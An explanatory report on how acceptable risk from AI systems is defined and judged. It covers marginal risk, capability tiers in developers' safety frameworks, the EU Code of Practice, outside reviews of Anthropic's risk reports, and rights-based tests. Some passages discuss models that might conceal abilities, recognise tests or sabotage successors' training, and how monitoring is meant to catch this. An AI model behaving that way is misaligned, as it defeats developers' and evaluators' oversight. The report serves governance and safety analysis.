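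The sharpest disagreement is over whether competitors' models should affect how much risk a developer accepts. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to that already posed by rivals' models. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, the company could relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk did not meaningfully increase.

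An expensive safeguard may protect nobody if criminals can simply switch to a rival's model, but Williams and colleagues show that this holds only if the criminals know about the other model, can switch easily, and gain nothing from using both. A company relying on this argument must also judge the rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, when it finds even its own hard to assess. The argument barely applies to accidents, such as bad health advice, because every additional user of an unsafe assistant is another person at risk.

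They compare this with the case of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could say that its carelessness made no difference, since exposure at the other four would have caused the cancer anyway. Some courts would hold all five operators liable.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* more bluntly calls marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. A commenter replied that there are only three to ten leading developers, so the marginal risk from one should be only three to ten times lower than the total. The original poster disagreed and imagined three developers, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one causes it is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. Without one developer, it is 1 − 0.2², or 96 per cent. That developer's marginal risk is therefore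 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total, although its own system is 80 per cent likely to cause a disaster.

Marginal risk is a good measure of how much a release changes risk, but it is poorly suited to judging whether the resulting level is acceptable. A provider that uses it should specify a dated baseline, use that baseline for every release, and also set a limit on total risk.

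### Weighing benefits

Under a cost-benefit criterion, a risk is acceptable if the good outweighs the harm. This includes the harm to people who would have been helped by a useful system that was refused, which a fixed limit can leave out. If the assistant in the example caused 52,000 deaths a year and prevented 60,000 by sending people to a doctor in time, it would pass a simple cost-benefit test because it would prevent 8,000 more deaths than it caused.

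HSE objects that such a criterion has no upper bound, so a large enough benefit could justify any risk. The 52,000 and the 60,000 are also different people. Medical regulators weigh benefit against risk, but a patient who takes a drug stands to gain from it, while an assistant may harm people who never use it. Losses of fundamental rights are even harder to weigh against convenience or profit.

Weighing benefits against risks is also difficult in practice. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit society should get for each death it risks. The regulators took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would miss much of the benefit of AI, since a scientific discovery may earn the AI's developer nothing. Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis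 copes badly with high uncertainty and with harms that nobody can quantify. They mention robust decision making as an alternative. Climate planners use it to test each option against many possible futures, but its suitability for advanced AI is largely untested.

Whoever sets the risk limit should consider benefits. Koessler and colleagues note that the common advice to ignore them applies later, when an assessor compares a particular system with the limit. A company whose system exceeds the limit should not be able to justify it by citing newly found benefits.

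### Acceptance by the people exposed

Few people have accepted an assistant's risks in any meaningful sense. Users may have clicked through its terms without learning how often it fails, and the families in a school's admissions queue may not know that it is involved. This matters because it seems natural to let people accept risks for themselves, as climbers do. HSE's limits leave some room for this, since the limit for workers is ten times as high as the one for people who have a risk imposed on them.

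van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, draw on the distinction between acceptance, which is a fact about what people put up with, and acceptability, which is a judgement about what they should have to put up with. People may accept a technology because they lack information or have no realistic alternative. A billion users therefore do not prove that an assistant's risk is acceptable. Consent counts for more when the person has accurate figures, could easily refuse and is the only one who can get hurt.

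### Limited, justified and open to revision

*Acceptable Misalignment* considers robots that keep learning after their makers release them. It argues that such a robot's behaviour can never fully agree with human values, so designers should ask when the remaining failures are acceptable. It proposes conditions that go beyond low probability and severity: the residual risk must be limited and justified, and the assessment must remain open to revision.

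To judge whether a risk is limited, van Lier and colleagues also consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether they are reversible, and whether small risks could add up. A risk is justified only if it is fair to those who bear it, which depends on who had the power to accept it and who can obtain protection or redress. Revision matters because circumstances change, as with their example of playground equipment that passed as safe until hotter summers made it hot enough to burn children.

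The conditions cover factors that a number alone does not measure. The admissions office that gets two distances wrong in 2,000 applications has a low error rate, but the risk is not justified because the families had no say and cannot contest a distance they never see. The same error rate would be much easier to defend if the office printed the measured distance on every letter and corrected mistakes before places were final.

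The billion-user assistant fails the first condition, since 52,000 deaths a year are not limited in any ordinary sense. Assessors can reach the right answer here without a threshold, but only because the case is so extreme. At 50 deaths a year, two conscientious assessors could disagree about whether the conditions are met, because van Lier and colleagues ask for risks to be contained "as far as reasonably possible" and don't specify a level. ALARP without a ceiling leaves much the same gap.

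Revision is also less useful if nobody can act on it. A provider can replace an online assistant overnight, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Van Lier and colleagues recommend introducing robots in stages, in organisations such as museums and hospitals before private homes, with the option to stop at each stage. Providers largely skipped those stages with chat assistants. The paper leaves open how its framework would apply to systems based on language models, so its conditions are best used as a second check on a system that has already met a numerical limit.

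### Who should set the level

The developer knows its system best and can set a risk limit today. Barrett and colleagues include setting one among their minimum steps for developers of general-purpose models. Most developers of the largest models state their limits as capabilities, not as amounts of harm. The objection to letting developers choose the acceptable level of risk is that they collect the revenue while other people bear much of the harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* warns that AI risk management is on course to suit large technology companies and their technical experts without sufficiently reducing harm.

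Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, and should ideally set the limits. A regulator can apply the same limit to all competitors, so no company can excuse its own risks by pointing to a worse one. It can also invite public objections, as Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation is doing by consulting on a new edition of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). But companies know more about what their models can do and how people use them, so a regulator would need access to their evidence and enough experts to check it. It would also have to decide how much value to place on a life and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor.

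The public should have a say in how much risk is acceptable because engineers have no special authority on that question. Ziosi and colleagues report proposals for public input on risk criteria, including panels of different groups with a stake in the outcome. Public consultation can lead to rules that a calculation of average risk would not produce. When Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) consulted on rules for work with lead, the responses confirmed continuing concern about employing people under 18 where exposure could be high, and the regulations banned the practice.

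An opinion poll would be a poor substitute for a panel. People might well respond differently to "a risk of 1 in 19,000" and "52,000 deaths a year", although in the example they are the same risk. Panel members can see both figures, question the company and hear from people who have been harmed. However, panels are slow, and whoever chooses the members can influence the result.

A panel can advise on which harms matter most and who should not have to bear them, and a regulator can turn that advice into a ceiling on risk for every company. Each company can then set a stricter limit for its own product, and must show its evidence. Until a regulator acts, a company can at least publish its limits before it tests the system, along with the names of the outsiders who helped choose them.

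### Matching the criterion to the harm

| Kind of harm | Criterion to use | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, mild and easy to put right, such as a small billing error | Cost-benefit balance or ALARP | Refund the people affected and count the errors |
| Death or serious injury, one person at a time | Fixed limit on individual risk, with ALARP below it | Apply the limit to the most exposed and most vulnerable users |
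| The same harm spread over a very large number of users | Cap on total harm per year, beside the individual limit | Include competing services in the total |
| One event that could kill many people | Limit on probability that tightens as the number of deaths rises | Keep a large safety margin |
| Errors by a system that replaces an existing service | No worse than the service it replaces | Measure the old service, and compare each group separately |
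| Misuse that other tools already make possible | Marginal risk | Fix the date of the baseline and limit the total |
| Harm only to a user who understands the risk | Informed consent, under a fixed ceiling | Check that the user could easily refuse |
| Unfair treatment or loss of a right | Justification to the people who bear it, with redress | Do not let benefits to others settle the matter |

Many uses belong in more than one row. A provider should release an assistant as a replacement for the parents' telephone line only if it does at least as well as the line, keeps each child's risk under the individual limit and stays within the yearly cap.

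## Capability limits set by developers of the most advanced models

For the most serious dangers, developers of the most advanced models mostly set limits based on what a model can do, rather than estimating the risk in each use. A developer defines risk tiers, which are levels of capability such as being able to automate AI research, and lists the safeguards a model needs at each tier. It then tests every new model to find out which tiers it has reached.

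Developers can set capability limits without knowing a model's intended purpose, but a capability does not necessarily lead to harm. Someone still has to judge how much risk remains once safeguards are in place, and whether that risk is acceptable.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice turns this approach into a procedure. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, the chairs who led the drafting say they assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

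Measure 4.1 deals with the acceptance criteria. For each systemic risk, a company that signs the Code must define tiers that meet three conditions:

- They describe what the model can do, although they may also take account of its tendencies or of risk estimates.
- They are measurable.
- At least one of them is a tier that the model has not yet reached.

Companies must use tiers for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For any other systemic risk, a company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must also explain how its criteria ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.

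The third condition requires companies to describe the safeguards for each tier in advance and to estimate when one of their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. However, no tier has to be a final limit. When a model reaches the highest defined tier, the company can add another tier with more safeguards and carry on.

Under Measure 4.2, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the risks again.

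Measure 7.2 requires the company to justify in detail, in its report, why the risks are acceptable, describe how it decided to proceed, and state whether outsiders influenced the decision. The company must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, if it argues that a model is safe because the model cannot finish a certain kind of task unaided, one such condition is somebody connecting the model to tools that let it finish.

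The Code does not set a limit on how capable a model may be or how much risk may remain. The company chooses the tiers, the safeguards and the standard of acceptability, then judges its own model against them. It has to justify its choices as "appropriate", which is more than Article 9 requires of the provider of a high-risk system. But two companies could set very different limits for the same danger and both follow the procedure correctly.

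### How wide the safety margin should be

Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin in case the model improves after the assessment, the tests missed something, or the safeguards fail.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sets a tier at a score of 50 per cent on a set of difficult tasks, and its new model scores 38 per cent. With earlier models, outside testers who had more time got scores about a fifth higher, which would bring this one to about 46 per cent. The company also expects further training over the next six months to add six points. The total of about 52 per cent is above the 50 per cent threshold, so the company should treat the model as having already reached the tier.

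It is hard to know how large a safety buffer to add. Early versions of Anthropic's policy used a sixfold buffer, measured in the scale of training, between a tested model and the danger level. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced this with informal estimates in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure. Outsiders can check a sixfold buffer far more easily than an informal estimate.

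A safeguard can also fail because the developer has not switched it on for all traffic, which testing the safeguard itself would not reveal. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on some traffic between May 2025 and April 2026.

Some invented figures show how much coverage matters. If a filter stops 99 per cent of dangerous requests in tests, the company might assume that 1 per cent get through. But if 5 per cent of all traffic bypasses the filter, and dangerous requests are as common there as elsewhere, the share that gets through is

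0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595, or about 6 per cent.

The true figure is six times the measured one. Improving the filter to 99.9 per cent would barely change the true figure, so the safety margin has to allow for cases where no filter is running as well as for the filter's mistakes.

### Three companies' limits on automated research

Most large developers have a capability tier for AI that can do AI research. The worry is that such a model could speed up the development of its successors until people can no longer check them properly. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. For OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the table below gives the wording of their 2025 frameworks as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). All three companies revise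 their documents periodically.

| Company | Trigger | Safeguards | Wording on the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | Logs of all critical development work, tests for harmful tendencies, security research, published risk reports with outside review | The company explains whether benefits justify the risks |
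| OpenAI (2025) | A new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development | Defines "severe harm" by numbers of victims and money lost, without a probability |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A "critical capability level" for machine-learning research | Stronger security against theft, based on levels from the research institute RAND | "Heightened risk of severe harm", undefined |

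Anthropic and OpenAI both set limits based on the speed of progress, Anthropic at a doubling and OpenAI at a factor of five. If AI tools made a company's research three times as fast, that would be well past Anthropic's limit and well short of OpenAI's. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI measures against 2024 and Anthropic against the fastest extended progress it has seen without much help from AI. Both limits are measurable, but neither company has shown that its own figure marks the point where the risk stops being acceptable.

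Doubling the rate of progress is also a higher bar than it sounds. Anthropic gives an example in which, over a year, computing power triples and software becomes three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so the gain has to be

9 × 9 = 81-fold.

A model that merely doubled each researcher's output might come nowhere near that. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress stayed constant, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. Its reason is that the threshold is there to catch runaway self-improvement, and steady progress might well stay steady. (The policy has a separate threshold for models that might sabotage the training of their successors, a danger that does not depend on the overall pace.)

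The table also doesn't show that Anthropic has changed what it promises about safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research group on AI governance, says the first version of the policy defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that unconditional promise. The policy now lists plans that the company expects to carry out whatever others do, and separately lists recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

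The industry column contains the stricter test. At the tier for automated research, a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not significantly raise the chance of a catastrophe, whether caused by outsiders, its own staff or the models themselves. Anthropic promises to meet this standard, delaying development if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If all its competitors have strong safety measures, it promises to match or exceed them.

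Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will determine how fast AI develops. That could well be true, but the policy no longer sets a level of risk at which the company must stop regardless of what its rivals do. As checks, the policy requires the company to admit when a model poses a significant absolute risk, and requires its board and an independent trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk. In other cases, the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision.

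Measure 4.2 of the EU Code has no exception for the behaviour of competitors, although a company could try to write one into its own criteria.

A company can also pause training or release when no model has reached a tier. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The company made these decisions at its own discretion, and there is no published limit from which outsiders could determine when it should pause again.

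### How the frameworks scored on stated risk

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, published ratings of 12 companies' frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

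For each criterion, a company could score from 0 per cent, for not mentioning the subject, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. A sentence beginning "we will" scored higher than one beginning "we may consider". One researcher initially rated three of the groups and another rated the fourth, then two more checked the results for consistency.

| | Overall score | Score for analysing and evaluating risk |
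|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 17% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 39% |

Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent overall. The bottom row of the table shows a hypothetical company that adopted the best commitment any company had made on each criterion. It would score three times the median, so companies could improve a good deal by adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

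Companies scored among their lowest on risk tolerance, the maximum risk they are willing to accept. Meta scored highest with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, and almost all the others scored below 10. No company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Almost none described asking outsiders or the public for guidance.

OpenAI came closer than most developers to setting a limit on risk. Its framework counts a harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely hurt, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. But it doesn't limit the risk, because it doesn't say what probability of such a harm is acceptable. Suppose a disaster would kill 5,000 people. At a probability of one in 1,000 a year, the expected toll is five deaths a year, and at one in a million it is one death every 200 years. OpenAI's definition is compatible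 with either. xAI's figures, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, also lack a probability.

The companies also stated no measurable standard that their protections against misuse had to meet, such as letting through fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get round them. So even where a company specified the trigger clearly, a reader could not work out how much risk would remain after the company responded.

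These ratings assess documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. A framework could also score well with a threshold in the wrong place, because the ratings are based on whether a commitment exists, not whether it is wise. The criteria come from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on the ratings, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

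Those are reasons to distrust small differences in rank, but they do little to weaken the finding on risk tolerance, because anyone can check the frameworks for a probability. The ranking is also out of date, because Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since rewritten.

Stelling and colleagues describe a case that shows how easily a company can change its own limits. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer included them.

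### What happened when outsiders checked a developer's conclusion

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, so outsiders can examine its reasoning as well as its rules. In August 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. (A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.)

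Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for that rating by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that their known misalignment would probably do little harm. It also claims that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company's controls would probably prevent a catastrophe from the remaining kinds of misalignment. The report lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

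METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

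The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating, because it affects whether the developer's next model is likely to be safe too. Good training or close monitoring may also keep the next model safe, but an argument based on limited capability weakens with each more capable model. Under Measure 7.2, a company relying on limited capability should state the capability level at which its justification will no longer hold, and have another justification ready before its models reach that level.

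Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could redact or veto the review, although it made no redactions. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A second review, with much more access, raised doubts about whether tiers are as measurable as the Code assumes. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In February, before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that a model had crossed its research threshold was increasingly difficult and required assessments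 "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic also makes that judgement itself. Its policy requires a full outside review only if the company both concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and significantly redacts the public report. If the company decides in a doubtful case that the model has not crossed the threshold, the policy does not require a review. The independent trust can still request one, and Anthropic did give METR access, but a better rule would require the review whenever the company cannot confidently rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

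Even evaluators who have access to a developer's evidence may be unable to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That concern is legitimate, particularly if faster progress is itself the danger, but the redactions mean that everyone else must rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

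Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that much of the debate is about having outsiders verify companies' safety claims, but the more basic problem is that companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims that anyone could verify or refute. A rating of "low" is not such a claim, but a tier with a number, a stated margin and a stated remaining risk would be.

### Whether capability is the right thing to limit

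The main advantage of capability tiers is that a company can test for them before release, while it can still withhold the model, and that the results apply to every product built on the model, provided the testers had the same tools that users will have. Tiers also let a company agree on safeguards before it is under pressure to launch. By contrast, an error in one uncertain input to a risk estimate, such as the number of criminals who might try an attack, can change the estimate a hundredfold.

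The risk still depends on how many attacks are attempted, even when the company stops estimating that number. Suppose a model at a given tier gives an attacker a 1 in 100 chance of success per attempt. With ten attempts a year, the model contributes to an average of one disaster every ten years. With 1,000, it contributes to ten a year, so the risk is 100 times higher at the same tier. A company that ignores the number of attempts is therefore making an assumption about it without writing it down. Yet ten of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues rated scored 10 per cent or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as the skills of attackers.

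The second weakness of tiers, and of capability tests in general, is that they miss everyday harm, such as wrong doses for children. This harm can even fall as a model moves towards the tier for dangerous research, because a more capable model may calculate doses better and so harm fewer children per million questions. A company that looks only at its tiers would miss that improvement.

Anthropic acknowledges that its policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to its usage rules and other work. The EU Code goes a little further by including risks to fundamental rights among the types of systemic risk and allowing criteria other than tiers for them. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the unfair ranking of school applicants may not qualify, because a much weaker model can do it.

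Koessler and colleagues sensibly proposed that a company first decide how much risk it will accept, use that figure to help set its capability tiers, and then rely mainly on the tiers for day-to-day decisions. The tiers would be useful because the company would already have worked out what level of capability poses too much risk. Most companies have set tiers without publishing that calculation.

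### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and sees more than the public does. A company that signs the Code must give the office its full framework within five business days of approving it, and a report on each model by the time of its release. The company may redact the report only where national security law justifies it, not to protect a lead over competitors. A company acting in good faith may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but it must promptly send the office an interim version containing its written justification for proceeding.

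The report must include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. Its staff can use these to check whether the model failed a task because it lacks the ability or because the test was badly designed.

Since 2 August 2026 the office has also had the enforcement powers in the AI Act, which apply whether or not a company has signed the Code. It can formally request documents and information, and evaluate a model itself if what it receives is not enough. The Commission can then require a company to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds for a fine include supplying misleading information.

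California has taken a narrower approach. As Stelling and colleagues explain, its law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. This encourages companies to keep their commitments but also to make weak ones, since it is hard to show that a developer has broken a commitment that says only that it "may consider" a pause.

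The AI Office can reject a vague framework because the Code requires measurable tiers and a detailed justification. But it has no figure of its own for acceptable risk, so in a dispute it would have to show that the company's reasoning is inadequate, not that the risk is above a legal limit. It could make that easier by using its power to request information to ask every developer what yearly probability of severe harm each tier is supposed to allow with its safeguards in place.

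## Risks to fundamental rights

Numerical limits suit deaths and injuries, but the AI Act also protects the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, education, non-discrimination and an effective remedy (a real chance to have a court correct a wrong). *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, Prinzie's post on the forum of the EU-funded standards project StandICT, notes that many methods exist for setting an acceptable risk to health and safety, but that methods are lacking for rights. Prinzie gives the example of software that decides who may enrol on a course. If it wrongly rejects a student, it may infringe the student's right to education, and the system's benefits typically cannot make up for that.

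Prinzie asked the forum to suggest methods and got one reply. Maria Ines Robles recommended explainable systems, cooperation between technical, legal and ethical experts, and a say for the people affected. Robles also cited a draft document about AI in network management. This is reasonable advice on how to hold the discussion, but it gives an assessor no criterion for accepting a risk.

### Why probability times severity fits badly

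Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 20,000 households, 2 per cent of which claim it fraudulently (all figures are invented). The city gives a general-purpose assistant their files, including letters and bank statements, and has it pick 1,000 households for a fraud check. Inspectors find fraud in 60 of them. The other 940 have done nothing wrong, but officials go through their finances, and some lose their payments until the check is over.

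To calculate the expected harm, an assessor would multiply 940 by the severity of a check, but that severity has no natural unit. Lost rent money can be counted in euros, but a loss of privacy may leave no visible trace. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) notes that the Commission said in its impact assessment for the Act that nobody could quantify the impact on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Courts sometimes attach a sum to such harm. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that payment was compensation for a past wrong, and it doesn't entitle anybody to make further unlawful transfers in exchange for the same sum.

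The harm may also fall mostly on one group. Suppose that somebody born abroad heads 2,000 of the households.

| Head of household | Households | Checked | Fraud found | Checked without cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 2,000 | 300 | 6 | 294 (14.7%) |
| Born in the country | 18,000 | 700 | 54 | 646 (3.6%) |
| All | 20,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 940 (4.7%) |

The average of 4.7 per cent hides a fourfold difference. This can happen even when the files don't mention a birthplace. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, explains that names and postcodes can act as proxies, seemingly neutral data that closely track a characteristic such as ethnicity. An expert on recruitment software told the agency that correcting one bias can make another worse, which is a particular problem for people in two disadvantaged groups.

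Rights also differ from scalds because the law divides interferences with rights, meaning anything that limits a person's enjoyment of them, into lawful and unlawful ones. The same fraud check may well be lawful if the household's declared income doesn't match its tax records, and unlawful if the only reason is a foreign surname. If the city cuts the number of surname-based checks from 300 to 30, that is an improvement, but the remaining 30 are still unlawful, and the city cannot accept them the way a kettle-maker accepts a few scalds. FRA stresses that providers can assess risks to rights, but only courts decide whether somebody has violated one.

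In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman see a difference in kind of harm between the proposal for the AI Act and older EU rules on health and the environment. The older rules deal with physical harm that scientists can measure, while violations of rights are hard to quantify.

Even probability, the easier half of the formula, can be manipulated. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a harm can look very unlikely in a single interaction but quite likely over a year. They also describe assessors who assign a harm zero probability if nobody has recorded a case, which gives them a reason to record as little as possible. For example, a benefits office that kept no complaint records could report that it had never wrongly stopped a payment. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability so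 that a provider cannot pick the most favourable one.

### The Charter's test as an acceptance criterion

Courts have their own test for which interferences people must accept, set out in Article 52(1) of the Charter. A law must provide for any limitation of a right, and the limitation must respect the essence of that right, the core that has to survive. It must also be necessary, be proportionate, and genuinely serve a recognised public interest or protect other people's rights. The ADAPT Centre (2025), an Irish research centre, emphasises that even a proportionate limitation must respect the essence of the right.

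The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Its rights mostly apply to private companies through ordinary legislation, such as data protection and equality law, so a private provider that used the Charter's necessity and proportionality test as an acceptance criterion would largely be doing so voluntarily. The European Commission's *Revised operational guidance on taking account of fundamental rights* (2025) is a precedent for applying the test before anything has gone wrong. Under the guidance, officials check their own proposals for limitations of rights at an early stage, gather data on necessity and proportionality, and look for less intrusive alternatives.

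Before applying the test, an assessor for the housing-benefit check would name the rights at stake, which include privacy, data protection, social assistance, non-discrimination and an effective remedy.

1. **Basis in law.** The city needs a legal rule that allows it to analyse claimants' files for this purpose and is clear enough for claimants to foresee it. Without one, the assessment ends here, even if every household the assistant picked turned out to be fraudulent.
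2. **Essence.** If the city stopped payments on the assistant's word and allowed no appeal, nothing would remain of the right to an effective remedy. No amount of recovered money could justify that.
3. **A genuine aim.** Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but the assistant must actually serve it. Random checks on 1,000 households would find about 20 cases and the assistant finds 60, so it helps overall. Among households headed by somebody born abroad, however, it finds 6 cases in 300 checks. That is 2 per cent, no better than drawing lots, and it picks these households about four times as often as the others. For them the assistant fails.
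4. **Necessity.** Suppose the city corrects that fault, and the assistant still finds 60 cases. If a simple comparison of declared income with tax records also finds 60 in 1,000 checks, nobody needs to read letters and bank statements, and the assistant fails however accurate it is.
5. **Proportionality.** If the simple comparison finds only 30 cases, the assessor has to weigh the other 30 against what innocent households go through. If payments continue during the check and an official decides within two weeks, the burden may well be proportionate. If payments stop for two months and families fall behind with the rent, 30 more cases hardly justify it.

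The order of the steps matters because passing a later step can't make up for failing an earlier one. The assessor uses numbers as evidence about the aim, the alternatives and the burden, and never has to convert privacy into euros. The city can also write down its answers in advance as acceptance criteria. It might require that payments continue during every check, that an official give each household reasons, and that no group face unfounded checks more than 1.25 times as often as another. The Charter doesn't specify the 1.25 limit, so whoever chooses it has to justify it.

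The test also leaves a larger gap because it covers whether a planned interference is justified, but not how often a system may deviate from the plan. If an update leads the assistant to pick households by surname, that is unauthorised discrimination, and its probability before release is a residual risk in the ordinary sense. The city still needs a limit for that probability, so the Charter resolves only part of Prinzie's question.

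A provider cannot apply the necessity test to a general-purpose assistant as a whole, because an interference with a right can be judged necessary or unnecessary only in relation to a particular aim, and the assistant has none. The assessor has to test each use in the use register separately, and for many uses only the deployer knows the legal basis and the alternatives.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before use. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe how, for how long and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if the risks materialise. They do not have to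 assess whether the use is necessary or proportionate. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that the duty is only a minimum and that national authorities may scrutinise public-sector systems more rigorously, whereas the Act fully harmonises the duties on providers. On that reading, a national government could require its cities to apply the full Charter test, including necessity and proportionality.

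### Judging severity without a common unit

An assessor with 300 rows in a register also has to decide which interferences to examine first. The usual criteria are the three measures of severity in the UN's 2011 *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*: scale (how grave the impact is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (how far those people can be restored to the position they were in before).

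| Impact | Scale | Scope | Remediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The household has to hand over documents | Slight | 940 households | An apology and deletion of the data go most of the way |
| Payments stop for two months | Serious | 50 households | Back payment covers the money but not the worry |
| The household loses its home | Grave | 3 households | Very poor |

An impact can be severe on one criterion alone, so the three evictions come first. A calculation of expected harm could easily put them last. If handing over documents costs each of the 940 households €20 worth of time, the total is 940 × €20 = €18,800. If each eviction costs €6,000 in removal and storage, the total is 3 × €6,000 = €18,000. The paperwork would then outrank the evictions, because the calculation leaves out the harms of losing a home that have no recorded cost.

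Gasiola and colleagues recommend a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor sets a threshold for severity and estimates probability only for the impacts above it. An assessor who began with probability might discard the evictions, which affect 0.015 per cent of households, before considering how severe they were. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act already works this way. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, because the intrusion is severe, without any calculation of probability.

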